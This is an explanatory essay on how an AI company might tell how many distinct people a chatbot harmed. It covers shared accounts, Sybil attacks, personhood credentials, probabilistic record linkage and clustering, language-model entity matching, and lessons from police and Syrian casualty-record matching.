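Very little of this evidence normally reaches the model during a conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says that Claude typically can't verify who it is speaking with. If a user says she is a nurse, or that she asked the same question yesterday, Claude has to judge from the context how plausible this is.

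Claude's basic interface for developers is stateless, so the developer's software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic can also store the conversation on its own servers, but this links the messages of one conversation, and several people may have written them. The developer's software sends the user code in a separate field from the messages, and Anthropic describes it as an aid to detecting abuse, not as something for the model to read. So a company may know that a request comes from user 4127 while the model sees only a question about a missed pill.

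The model can lose information even within a session. Developers can replace the messages in a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the first missed dose, the model will treat the second as the first. Developers can also write the earlier messages themselves, including Claude's replies, so a history of fifty missed doses may describe events that never happened.

Stored memory fills some of these gaps. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, and some developers build similar features into their own products. Memory is the only item on the list that routinely gives the model itself evidence of repetition, but it is also the least reliable, because the software selects what to keep and the user can delete it or switch the feature off. OpenAI's temporary safety summaries cover even less than stored memory does.

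A chatbot's memory is usually tied to an account, so if two sisters share a login, it may combine them into one woman with a heart condition, a toddler and a university exam. This mistake can cause new harm if the chatbot tells the healthy sister to avoid a medicine she needs, or doesn't warn the sick one because it has already warned the other.

When Claude doesn't know who is asking, Anthropic's constitution suggests that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them, as though it were setting a policy. This works well when many people each ask a question once, but less well when one person asks it fifty times, because the best reply to first-time askers may be wrong for that person.

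### Several people behind one login

Shared accounts are too common for a company to treat as oddities. Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *She'll just grab any device that's closer*, found that household members often shared devices and accounts, including phones they considered personal. Some people lent a phone for a few minutes, and others shared one account for years. Some sharing was accidental, as when someone picked up a tablet and used whichever account was already logged in.

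In other places, people are expected to share their devices. Sambasivan and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, interviewed women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh whose relatives expected to borrow and look through their phones. To keep some privacy, the women locked apps, used private modes, deleted individual messages or whole histories, and avoided some uses. A woman who asks a chatbot about a violent husband may have the strongest reasons to delete the conversation. If she asks again a month later, the company may have no trace of the first harm, and the messages it does have may be stored under her husband's name.

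Coworkers share accounts for convenience. *Normal and Easy* (Song et al., 2019), a survey of workers, found that they treated account sharing as a normal way of working together, but one of their main complaints was that nobody could tell who had done what. An investigator trying to find out which employee received harmful advice through a shared account would have the same problem.

Researchers who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or songs, have tried to tell apart people who share an account so that they can make better suggestions. If a father likes westerns and his daughter likes cartoons, a system that treats them as one person will recommend badly to both. Bento and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns*, analysed a competition in which entrants knew the members of each household and had to work out which of them had rated a film.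 For 5,450 ratings, their method chose the right person about 96% of the time. When people rated films was a much more useful clue than the ratings themselves, because members of a household tended to rate at different times.

Their method had an advantage that a chatbot company usually lacks. It could learn from earlier ratings that carried the right person's label, and it knew who the possible people were. Amy Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to separate people without such labels. They first described each film by a list of numbers, *v*, capturing features such as how romantic or violent it is. A person's rating, *r*, is then roughly

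*r* = *u* · *v* + *b*,

where *u* describes how much the person likes each feature and *b* is how generous they are in general. If every rating on an account comes from one person, a single *u* and *b* should fit all of them. On a graph with the film's features along some axes and the rating along another, the points lie close to one flat surface. If Ines gives comedies five stars and horror films one, while Viktor does the opposite, no single surface fits, but two surfaces do. The algorithm estimates how many surfaces the account needs and assigns each rating to one of them.

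Zhang and colleagues could reliably identify a significant fraction of shared accounts this way. People with similar tastes are hard to tell apart, and one person with varied tastes can look like two. The second problem is severe with chatbot users. A woman may write crisply about spreadsheets in the afternoon and despairingly about her divorce at night, and software that sorts messages by topic and time might count her as two people.

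Later work groups whole sessions instead of single choices. *Identifying Users behind Shared Accounts in Online Streaming Services* (Jiang et al., 2018) builds a graph connecting listening sessions with the items played in them, and uses it to sort an account's sessions by likely user. This is closer to the chatbot case, but it assumes that each session has only one user, which is false when a child takes over the keyboard halfway through.

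These methods are also difficult to test, because usually nobody knows who was using a shared account. Researchers often combine the histories of separate users into one artificial account instead, and check whether the software can separate them. Strangers chosen at random are probably easier to tell apart than sisters who live together, so these tests are likely to overstate how well the methods work for families. A company could use the methods to flag accounts that may be shared, but it would be reckless to rely on them alone to decide which sister should receive an apology.

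### One person behind many logins

One person with many accounts is hardest to detect when they are trying to hide. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described one such case, involving the person responsible for the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had banned that person's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its system for detecting people who return after a ban missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after the name became public. One case can't show how often the system fails, but it shows that a company with a strong reason to connect two accounts can miss the link until it gets a name. Harmed users usually have less reason to hide, but companies may also put less effort into looking for them.

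Some people have a reason to pose as multiple victims. If a company pays €100 to each person its chatbot harmed, a man who was harmed once can collect €5,000 by claiming through fifty accounts. He can also get a rare fault fixed sooner by making it look widespread.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur analysed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which focused on networks that protect files by storing copies on several computers. If one attacker pretends to be all of those computers, the attacker holds every copy and the copies offer no protection.

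Douceur asked whether a network could prevent one attacker from posing as several computers without a central authority to vouch for its members. The network could give every supposed computer a demanding task and reject any that failed, but an attacker with enough resources can do several computers' work. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest computer the network accepts can pass as ⌊ρ⌋ computers (ρ rounded down), so one with 7.8 times the resources can pass as seven.

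Even this limit holds only if the network tests everyone simultaneously. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine each time and create as many identities as they like. Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three recommendations, an attacker with three accepted identities can recommend an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

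An AI company is a central authority for its own accounts and can refuse to open them, but it can't directly see the people behind them. Its usual checks are resource tests of the kind Douceur described. If each account requires a phone number, a man with twelve SIM cards can register as twelve people. A phone check may be enough to protect a €5 voucher, but not a large compensation payment.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

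Proof of personhood tries to test for something much harder to buy in bulk than SIM cards. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed gatherings held at the same time in different places, where each attendee would receive one token. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the gatherings meet Douceur's requirement that the tests be simultaneous. Other schemes rely on government documents or biometrics. World ID, for example, uses iris scans to check whether someone has already enrolled.

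*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for a personhood credential system. An issuer should give each eligible person at most one credential. Each person should also be able to use the credential under a different pseudonym with each service, so that services can't link that person's activity, even by cooperating with each other and the issuer.

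These requirements seem to conflict, since recognising someone twice normally means having a label for them. Cryptography can reconcile them by making the label depend on the service:

1. Ines's phone creates a secret number, *s*. The issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds a scrambled version of the number to a list of valid credentials.
2. When she joins chatbot A, her phone calculates a tag by hashing the secret together with the service's name, *H*(*s*, A).
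3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the tag comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one.
4. If she tries to open a second account with A, her phone produces the same tag, and A recognises it. With chatbot B, it produces *H*(*s*, B), which looks unrelated.

If each of the fifty dosing records carried such a tag, the company could count the different tags to find out how many credentials were involved, without knowing anyone's name. It could also include the month in the calculation, so that each person's tag changed monthly. The company could then still detect repeated harm to the same person within October, but someone harmed once in September and once in October would look like two people.

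The protection against linkage has a similar drawback. If two chatbots each tell the same man to skip his medicine, neither company can discover that he is a repeat victim, because the system is designed to prevent it. One remedy would be a joint register of harms whose own name is used to calculate people's tags. Everyone who reported to it would have one tag there, whichever chatbot had harmed them, and the companies still couldn't connect a person's ordinary conversations. But the register would count only people who chose to report.

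The guarantee also depends on the issuer. One person may get a credential from each of several independent issuers, so a service that accepts four issuers could mistake one person for four. If someone loses their phone and their replacement credential has a new secret number, their old and new tags won't match. The issuer can cancel the old credential to stop anyone else from using it, but the company's earlier records will still appear to concern a different person.

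Lending and selling credentials is harder to prevent, because the mathematics proves only that somebody used a valid one. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied Idena, a network whose members prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same scheduled time. They found that some organisers paid people to pass the tests and kept control of the resulting accounts. The people were real and distinct, as the tests required, but one organiser could act as all of them. Expiring credentials and repeated face checks make this more expensive, but a cooperating owner can pass a face check and hand the phone back.

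A credential also does little to stop many people from posing as one. On the priority view and under limited aggregation, fifty people who each lost one unit could gain by presenting their losses as one person's loss of fifty. They would only need to share one valid credential for every tag to match.

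## How are separate records matched to one person?

Two sessions that share no login, payment card or credential may still come from the same person, and a company can look for signs of this in their content. Statisticians have long compared records in this way. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first computer program for it to 1959, when Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records. The program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

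Registry clerks wrote down the same few facts about every couple, which made Newcombe's matching easier. Chatbot users mention whatever comes up, so a company has much less information to match on, but it would follow the same steps. It would choose what to compare, pick out the pairs of sessions worth comparing, score each pair, decide which scores are high enough to link two sessions, and group the linked sessions by person.

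### Choosing fields and pairs

A field is one kind of information that a record may hold, such as a town or a forename. A birth register has a column for each field, but in a conversation, software has to extract the fields from ordinary sentences. It can easily make mistakes, such as taking Clara to be the user's name when the user writes "my sister Clara thinks I should skip it". The software also has to record each value in one standard form, so that Gent, Ghent and Gand count as one town.

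The most useful fields stay the same for one person and differ between people. A person's job can change from one record to the next. Sex rarely changes, but it rules out only about half of everyone else. Many fields will be blank, because most people don't tell a chatbot their name. A blank is usually not evidence for or against a match, and software that counts it as a disagreement will wrongly treat some records from one person as belonging to different people.

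Comparing every session with every other quickly becomes impractical, because *n* sessions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a chatbot harmed 5,001 people twice each, in separate sessions, the 10,002 sessions would form 50,015,001 pairs, of which only 5,001 would come from the same person. A million sessions would form about 500 billion pairs.

Blocking reduces the work by comparing only records that have something in common. If the users come from a hundred towns of equal size, comparing only sessions from the same town leaves about 500,000 pairs, or 1% of the total. But people move house, and some name the town where they work. If a tenth of the true pairs name different towns, blocking by town leaves them out of every later step. A second round of blocking on another field recovers many of these pairs. If 60% of true pairs agree on some detail about the user's family, and the two fields fail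 independently, both rounds miss only 4% of true pairs.

Blocking cut the number of pairs of Syrian death records to compare from 65 billion to about 43 million, according to *A geeky deep-dive*, a post by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. But blocking can also separate records of the same victim. In *Blocking Methods Applied to Casualty Records from the Syrian Conflict*, Sadosky, Shrivastava and colleagues (2015) found that traditional blocking did this about half the time, while a method based on hashing did it less than 1% of the time.

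Hashing methods of this kind use the whole record instead of one or two fields. The software cuts each record into short fragments of text, uses a hash function to turn each fragment into a number, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two records have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined fragments that appears in both. The software repeats this with, say, forty hash functions in ten sets of four, and compares two records only if all four numbers match in at least one set. Two records that have 80% of their combined fragments in common have a 99.5% chance of being compared, and two with 20% in common have a 1.6% chance.

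### Scoring one pair

A company could link two sessions if they agree on every field, or on all but one. Such rules are quick, but they give a match on a large city the same weight as a match on a very unusual family history. Binette and Steorts report that studies in epidemiology consistently favour methods based on probability.

The best-known of these methods comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who turned Newcombe's approach into a formal theory at Statistics Canada in 1969. Their model gives each field two numbers:

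- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records come from the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they come from different people.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a record-linkage program developed by the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. A perfect identifier has *m* = 1 and *u* = 0. An account number has a lower *m* because some people have second accounts, and a higher *u* because some people share logins.

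Suppose a woman called Ines tells a chatbot in March that she skipped a heart pill on its advice and felt worse. In May, a woman called Marta reports the same thing. Both records describe a woman who lives in Ghent and whose father repairs church organs. They could come from one woman who gave a false name, or from two women.

A field's weight is log₂(*m*/*u*) when it agrees and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) when it disagrees. Each positive bit of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to one person, and each negative bit halves them.

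| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.9 | 0.01 | agrees | +6.5 |
| Family detail | 0.6 | 0.005 | agrees | +6.9 |
| Forename | 0.95 | 0.01 | disagrees | −4.3 |

The weights add up to 9.1 bits, which multiplies the odds that the two sessions came from one woman by about 545. Each of the 10,002 sessions has one true partner and 10,000 others that belong to someone else, so the prior odds for a random pair are 1 to 10,000. The evidence raises them to 545 to 10,000, which is a probability of about 5%.

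If both women had been called Ines, the probability would have been 99%. If the May session had contained no forename, it would have been 52%. The probability also depends heavily on the prior. With a hundred million sessions and still only one true partner for each, a pair would need 26.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds, compared with 13.3 bits here.

More careful versions of the model give more weight to a match on a rare value than to a match on a common one. Two records with the name Xander are more likely to belong to the same person than two with the name John, because fewer people are called Xander. Software can also give partial credit for near matches such as "Ines" and "Inez", as the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* describes.

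The company rarely knows *m* and *u* in advance. It can estimate *u* from random pairs of sessions, since almost all of them come from different people. To estimate *m*, it needs pairs that it knows belong to the same person, or it can use the EM algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at *m* and *u*, calculates each pair's probability of being a match, and re-estimates both numbers from all the pairs, weighted by those probabilities. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. The final estimates can still be wrong, especially when true pairs are rare or the model's assumptions are false.

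### When the fields are not independent

The model adds the weights for town and family detail because it assumes that, once we know whether two records belong to the same person, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. This assumption fails for sisters, who often live in the same town and have the same father.

Suppose that 1 in 20 pairs of different people in the same town share the family detail, instead of 1 in 200, perhaps because many users have relatives nearby or because Ghent has an unusual number of organs. Once the town agrees, the detail is then worth only 3.6 bits. The probability of a match for Ines and Marta falls from about 5% to 0.5%. If two sessions agree on town and family but one gives no name, it falls from 52% to about 10%. Software that assumed the two details were independent would still calculate 52%.

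The assumption can also cause false splits. Someone who gives a false name to protect their privacy may well give a false town too. Under the assumption, the numbers above imply that both fields disagree in 0.5% of true pairs. If half of the people who change their name also change their town, the real figure is 2.5%, and the model treats the double disagreement as five times stronger evidence against a match than it is.

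Binette and Steorts describe work in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. The fields in most chat sessions are probably poor at telling people apart.

The same values of *m* and *u* don't work for every comparison. On a shared family account, almost everyone lives in the same town and has the same relatives, so agreement on those fields is almost no evidence that two sessions came from the same person. The different forenames are then nearly all the evidence, and they suggest two people.

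### Links, non-links and the middle zone

Fellegi and Sunter's method can leave a pair undecided. The company sets limits on the rates of false links and missed matches, and the software ranks the possible patterns of agreement by weight. It links pairs from the highest weight down until false links reach their limit, and rejects pairs from the lowest weight up until missed matches reach theirs. People review the remaining pairs. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved no other rule with the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review.

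For the 10,002 sessions, if every session has all three fields and the fields are independent, the patterns look like this:

| Fields that agree | Weight in bits | Probability of one person | Pairs from one person | Pairs from two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.0 | 99.0% | 2,566 | 25 |
| Town and forename | 11.7 | 25.6% | 1,710 | 4,976 |
| Family detail and forename | 10.2 | 10.3% | 285 | 2,475 |
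| Town and family detail | 9.1 | 5.2% | 135 | 2,475 |
| One or none | 1.9 or less | under 0.04% | 305 | about 50 million |

If the company links only the top row and rejects only the bottom one, its automatic links are nearly all correct, but they include only about half of the true pairs. Ines and Marta go to a human reviewer, along with about 12,000 other pairs, which takes about a thousand hours at five minutes a pair. The reviewer can read both conversations in full and may notice that Ines takes a beta blocker while Marta takes a blood thinner, but often the full conversations will add no useful detail.

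In practice, the thresholds are less scientific than the theory suggests. Binette and Steorts note that real error rates tend to differ from those the model predicts, because its assumptions are false. For the 1990 US census, staff chose thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) still describes the choice as subjective.

Benjamin Tepping suggested in 1968 that organisations should choose thresholds by cost. Suppose a false link costs a company €90, a missed link costs €10, and a review costs €2 and is always correct. If *p* is the probability that two sessions come from one person, linking them costs €90(1 − *p*) on average and keeping them apart costs €10*p*. Review is cheapest when *p* lies between 20% and about 98%. If *p* is 5%, the company should treat Ines and Marta as two people without a review.

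Putting numbers on these costs is partly a moral decision, since either error can change whose claim comes first. The costs also depend on how the linked records are used. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how records from prisons, probation and courts get a shared identifier once the probability that two records belong to the same person passes a threshold. A mistake there could affect someone for years.

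### From pairs to people

Pairwise decisions can contradict each other. Suppose a third session turns up in April, from someone in Ghent who doesn't give a name but whose father repairs church organs. With the original numbers, this session has a 52% chance of belonging with Ines's and the same chance of belonging with Marta's. If the company links every pair above 50%, it links the April session to both and therefore Ines to Marta, even though comparing those two directly gave a 5% chance that they were the same woman.

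The simplest way to group records is to follow every chain of links, which computer scientists call transitive closure. If A links to B and B links to C, all three are assigned to one person. This method ignores any decision that two records do not match, and one false link can create thousands of wrong pairs. *Transforming Pairwise Duplicates to Entity Clusters for High-quality Duplicate Detection* (Draisbach, Christen and Naumann, 2019) gives an example from Cora, a standard test set. Its two largest groups contain 238 and 149 records, so one false link between them would create 238 × 149 = 35,462 wrong pairs. If each record were a harm event, the count of victims would be too low by only one, but a single person would appear to have been harmed 387 times.

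Other rules require more support before adding a record to a group. Suppose sessions 1, 2 and 3 belong to Ines and sessions 4, 5 and 6 belong to Marta. The software has correctly linked 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, but it has also linked 3–4 by mistake and missed 4–6.

- Chaining puts all six sessions in one group.
- Star clustering starts from the session with the most links, which is session 3, and gives it everything linked to it directly. That makes {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the remaining sessions form {5, 6}.
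- Maximum clique clustering looks for the largest set in which every session links to every other. It takes {1, 2, 3} first, then {4, 5} and {6}. It could equally have taken {5, 6} and {4}.
- Extended maximum clique clustering starts in the same way but also admits a session that links to a large enough share of the group, for example half. Session 4 links to only one of Ines's three sessions, so it stays out. Session 6 links to one of the two in {4, 5}, so it gets in, and the result is correct.

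Correlation clustering instead looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest pairwise decisions. Here three groupings tie, with two contradictions each. All three put Ines's sessions together, but only one puts Marta's together. The software would need the weights of the links to choose between them. Finding the best grouping can also take too long for large sets of records, so programs use an approximation.

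Draisbach and colleagues tested nine clustering rules on real data and found that none was best overall. Extended maximum clique clustering and Markov clustering did best on data with larger groups. Markov clustering simulates random walks along the links between records and groups the records that a walk tends to stay among. The larger groups are the ones that matter to an investigator looking for people who were harmed many times.

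### Measuring a grouping

Precision falls when a grouping contains false merges, and recall falls when it contains false splits. The pairwise versions count pairs of records. If *TP* is the number of pairs that the software correctly put together, *FP* the number it wrongly put together and *FN* the number it wrongly kept apart, then

pairwise precision = *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*), and pairwise recall = *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*).

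BCubed measures calculate precision and recall for each record, then average each over all records. For record *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the group the software put it in and *T*(*i*) the full set of records that belong to the same person. The record's precision is |*P*(*i*) ∩ *T*(*i*)|/|*P*(*i*)|, the share of its group that belongs to that person. Its recall is |*P*(*i*) ∩ *T*(*i*)|/|*T*(*i*)|, the share of that person's records that ended up in its group.

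Star clustering put seven pairs of the six sessions together. Four of those pairs are correct, so its pairwise precision is 4/7. Six pairs of sessions actually come from the same person, so its pairwise recall is 4/6. BCubed scores each session separately. Session 4 is the only one of Marta's sessions in its group of four, so its precision is 1/4. Marta has three sessions in all, so its recall is 1/3. Averaged over all six sessions, BCubed precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.78.

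| Rule | Grouping | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | BCubed precision | BCubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Star | {1, 2, 3, 4} {5, 6} | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Maximum clique | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5} {6} | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Extended clique | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6} | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maximum clique clustering scores at least as well as star clustering on all four measures, even though, of the two, only star clustering finds the right number of victims. A company that only wants to count people might therefore choose the wrong method if it relied on these scores.

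*A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) points out that pairwise scores also give large groups too much influence. A person with thirty sessions contributes 435 true pairs, while ten people with three sessions each contribute a total of thirty. Someone harmed only once contributes none. BCubed scores reduce this imbalance, but a person with thirty sessions still counts thirty times as much as a person with one.

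Cappelli and colleagues therefore add a splitting error that counts each person once. If someone's records are in *p* groups, their score is (*p* − 1)/*p*, and the splitting error is the average score. The clique grouping splits Marta's records between two groups and keeps Ines's together, so its splitting error is 0.25. Cappelli and colleagues also argue that false merges generally deserve more weight because they are harder to undo. This makes sense for lists of scientific publications, which they study, but it is less obviously right for harm events, where a false split can hide the person who most needs help.

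All of these scores depend on a test set whose correct grouping is known. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* warns that precision measured on such a set is often close to 1 even when precision on the full data is much lower. It recommends drawing a sample of people and finding every record that belongs to each of them. Finding all ten records of one person in a database of 1,000,010 gives 45 matching pairs and ten million non-matching pairs. A chatbot company could ask a sample of volunteers to identify all their sessions, though people who hide their identity are unlikely to volunteer.

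### Bayesian methods and language models

The conflict over the April session arose because the model judged each pair separately. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each complete grouping instead. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the possibility that one woman wrote all three sessions. Four groupings remain, and their relative weights are the posterior odds from the pairwise model:

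- Three different women wrote them: 1.
- Ines wrote the April session: 1.08.
- Marta wrote the April session: 1.08.
- One woman wrote both the March and May sessions, and someone else wrote April's: 0.05.

Dividing by the total gives a 31% chance of three victims and a 69% chance of two. The chance that Ines wrote the April session falls from 52% to 34% because the model now includes the constraint that she and Marta can't both have written it.

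Listing every grouping is impossible for more than a few dozen records, so the software samples them. It repeatedly moves records between groups, visiting likely groupings more often. The company can then report how often any two sessions were grouped together, or how often each number of victims occurred. *Bayesian Graphical Entity Resolution Using Exchangeable Random Partition Priors* (2023) also includes this uncertainty in its precision and recall scores.

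The results depend on what the model assumes beforehand about the size of each group of matched records. Many standard clustering models assume that groups grow in proportion to the data, which would be odd for people, since existing users don't write more when a company gains a million new ones. Newer models keep the groups small. Speed was long the main obstacle, but Binette and Steorts describe a version that runs more than 200 times faster than its predecessor and can handle hundreds of thousands of records. More computing can't make up for missing information, though. They cite a mathematical result that, in some settings, accurate matching becomes impossible as records accumulate unless the number of fields also grows.

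Language models can compare two records without any list of fields, weights or training pairs, which makes them attractive for messy conversations. But unlike the Fellegi–Sunter model, they can become more prone to false matches as the set of linked records grows. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new record belonged to the same French company as a set of records already linked. They kept the new record the same and varied only how many linked records the model saw. When this number rose from one to sixteen, the rate of false matches with similarly named companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, and from 0.5% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.

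The models also found more of the true matches, but mostly because they became more likely to declare a match. They became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones. Longer prompts weren't the cause, because showing the same record sixteen times had little effect and usually made false matches rarer.

One wrong match also made another more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one record in a correct group of four with a record from another company, then offered the model a second record from that company. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted it 55% of the time, compared with 31% when all four records were correct. If a company used such a model to look for repeat victims, the model would add other people's sessions to those of people who already had many linked sessions, and some of the harm recorded in the worst cases might have happened to someone else.

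The experiments used company records, so the size of the effect for chat sessions is unknown. False matches rose where a single record was weak evidence of identity, but not for Czech and Bulgarian companies whose full address already identified them. Discouragingly, most chat sessions are more like the French records. When asked to sort a whole set of records at once, the models made the opposite error and left too many records out of their proper group.

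Requiring a higher probability before admitting a record to a group helped, but going back over the groups to remove doubtful members didn't. With a threshold set on labelled examples, five of the six open models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true pairs as when they compared each new record with only the first member of a group, with no detectable loss of precision. For the French companies, the labels came from official registration numbers. A chatbot company has no such register of who wrote what, so it would have to build its own set of labelled examples first.

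## What have police and human rights groups learned from matching victim records?

Police forces and human rights groups were matching victim records long before chatbots existed. They have often failed to notice that several records were about the same person, even though their records usually contain a name and sometimes a date of birth, which most chat sessions lack.

### Seven police records of one woman

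*Mining Police-Recorded Offence and Incident Data to Inform a Definition of Repeat* (Brimicombe, 2016) reconstructs the police history of a 20-year-old woman up to her murder. It has seven records in 342 days, including the murder. The surname is the same in every record, but the other details vary.

| Day | Record | Forename | Postcode | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incident | A | 1 | missing |
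| 187 | Incident | B | 2 | first number |
| 264 | Assault | A | 3 | missing |
| 288 | Incident | B | 4 | second number |
| 312 | Incident | B | 2 | third number |
| 335 | Incident | B | 2 | fourth number |
| 342 | Murder | A | 3 | missing |

When someone called for help, many police forces checked only whether the address or telephone number had come up before. A telephone check would have found nothing, because no number appears twice in her records. An address check would have found nothing until day 312, thirty days before the murder, and would have split her records among four apparent victims. Brimicombe notes that such checks can fail because victims of domestic abuse move house, the abuse may happen at the abuser's home or in the street, and the caller may be a relative.

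A force that counted only crimes would also have missed her, because the police had recorded only one crime before the murder. The other five records were "incidents", the category for calls in which the police identify no crime. The gaps between records shrank from 187 days to seven. Brimicombe suggests that the police could have seen this as a warning, given her other risk factors, but he admits he has only a few such cases to generalise from.

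The murdered woman's records were in two systems with no shared identifier. Brimicombe's method compares names, dates of birth, gender and home postcodes, after correcting errors such as a swapped day and month. To allow for variations in names, he joins the first three letters of the surname to the first two of the forename, so Jean Citizen and Jeannine Citizen both become "CITje". Jessica Citroen does too, and the other fields needed to tell such people apart are sometimes missing. Five of the murdered woman's seven records had no date of birth or gender, so the links between them presumably relied mostly on her name. Brimicombe doesn't report how often his method links records that belong to different people.

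Many police forces couldn't identify repeat victims. Brimicombe reports that when inspectors examined every force in England and Wales in 2013, nearly a third couldn't supply any data on repeat victims of domestic abuse. In a follow-up published in 2015, 24 of the 43 forces couldn't say how many calls came from repeat victims. The inspectors blamed old computer systems. Brimicombe thinks the method of analysis matters more, because he found the murdered woman's records without a shared identifier.

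Phoenix (2023), in *Improving Police Data Collection to Measure Repeat Demand*, looked more closely at the record systems by reading 325 domestic abuse case files from one English force. The incident reports should have covered most of the events but identified only the address. The crime reports had fields for the victim and the suspect but left out every event that the police didn't treat as a crime, about a third of domestic abuse events nationally. Officers also spelled names inconsistently or left out details.

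Phoenix recommends giving each person a number that contains no part of their name or other details, so that it stays the same when those details change. The force has since introduced such numbers. An officer who doesn't recognise a returning victim can still give her a second number.

### Fraud reports in Wales

*Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention*, Correia's study of repeat fraud victims in Wales, used reports to Action Fraud, then the UK's national reporting centre for fraud and computer crime. After removing 147 duplicates, she had 17,049 reports from two years, 11,844 from individuals and the rest from businesses and other organisations. She had to exclude one of the four Welsh police forces because its records lacked too many of the details needed for matching, which left 10,001 reports.

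Correia linked the reports using both exact and probabilistic matching, with date of birth as a key field. She found 350 repeat victims, who had made 787 reports. They were about 4% of the victims and had made 8% of the reports.

Correia reviewed 100 matched pairs to test the links and found no errors, though the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A review of matched pairs also can't show how many true pairs the software failed to link. Correia had set the software to avoid false merges, and she acknowledges that it may have missed some repeat victims as a result.

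The true share of repeat victims may have been higher. In a national survey for the year to March 2020, 12% of fraud victims and 11% of computer crime victims said it had happened to them more than once. The survey includes unreported crimes, and only about 8% of frauds reach the police. If each fraud had an independent 8% chance of being reported, then among people defrauded twice who appeared in the records at all, only about 4% would appear twice. The real figure may be higher, since someone who has reported one fraud may be more likely to report the next. But even perfect matching would miss many repeat victims.

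The two-year limit hid other repeat victims. Someone who reported one fraud a week before the study began and another a week after it began would look like a one-time victim. In general, the longer the period, the more repeat victims are counted. Brimicombe's solution is to count twelve months from each person's first recorded harm instead of using calendar years, so that harms in December and January count as a repeat, but the figures for any year are then complete only a year later.

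The rules for counting crimes also affected the results. Correia's *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data* explains that if a victim pays the same fraudster repeatedly, even for years, and reports all the payments together, the police may record one crime. If a hacker breaks into three of someone's accounts, the police generally record three crimes. In the Welsh data, 6% of computer crime victims were repeat victims, compared with 3% of fraud victims, but Correia thinks these rules may explain the difference. Action Fraud has since added an automatic "repeat victim" label to its records, and Correia expects the same rules to distort it.

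The police have little time to help a repeat victim before the next crime. Among repeat reports made within a year of the previous one, half came within twelve days. Excluding same-day reports, the median gap was forty days. Correia recommends offering help within two weeks to a month of the first report, but at the time Action Fraud passed reports to local forces only once a month. It has since switched to weekly.

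The type of crime could help investigators decide where to look. About two-thirds of repeat reports were in the same broad category as the person's previous report. But if matching software treated a shared category as evidence that two reports involved the same person, it would miss more of the people who suffered two different kinds of crime, and the data would overstate how often repeat victims suffer the same kind.

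### Many records of one death

Records of killings in Syria pose a different problem. A person can die only once, so two records of the same victim must describe the same event, and the only question is how many people the records describe.

Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) combined lists of killings from four Syrian human rights groups and the Syrian government for a United Nations report, *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic*. Their organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), started with 318,910 records from March 2011 to April 2014 that gave a name, a date and a place of death. Software grouped the records by details such as province and year. Five reviewers, three reading in Arabic and two in English translation, then decided which records described the same death.

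The reviewers combined matching records and compared the results again so they could find less obvious matches. They could decide that three records described one person even if two agreed on everything and the third gave a date a week later. They also looked for matches between neighbouring provinces and across the end of a year. They arrived at 191,369 victims.

In one test, a reviewer working in Arabic and another working in English made the same decision on 4,074 of 4,084 pairs of records. This suggests they applied the same standard, but it doesn't prove they were right. If two cousins with the same name died in the same town on the same day, both reviewers might wrongly treat them as one person.

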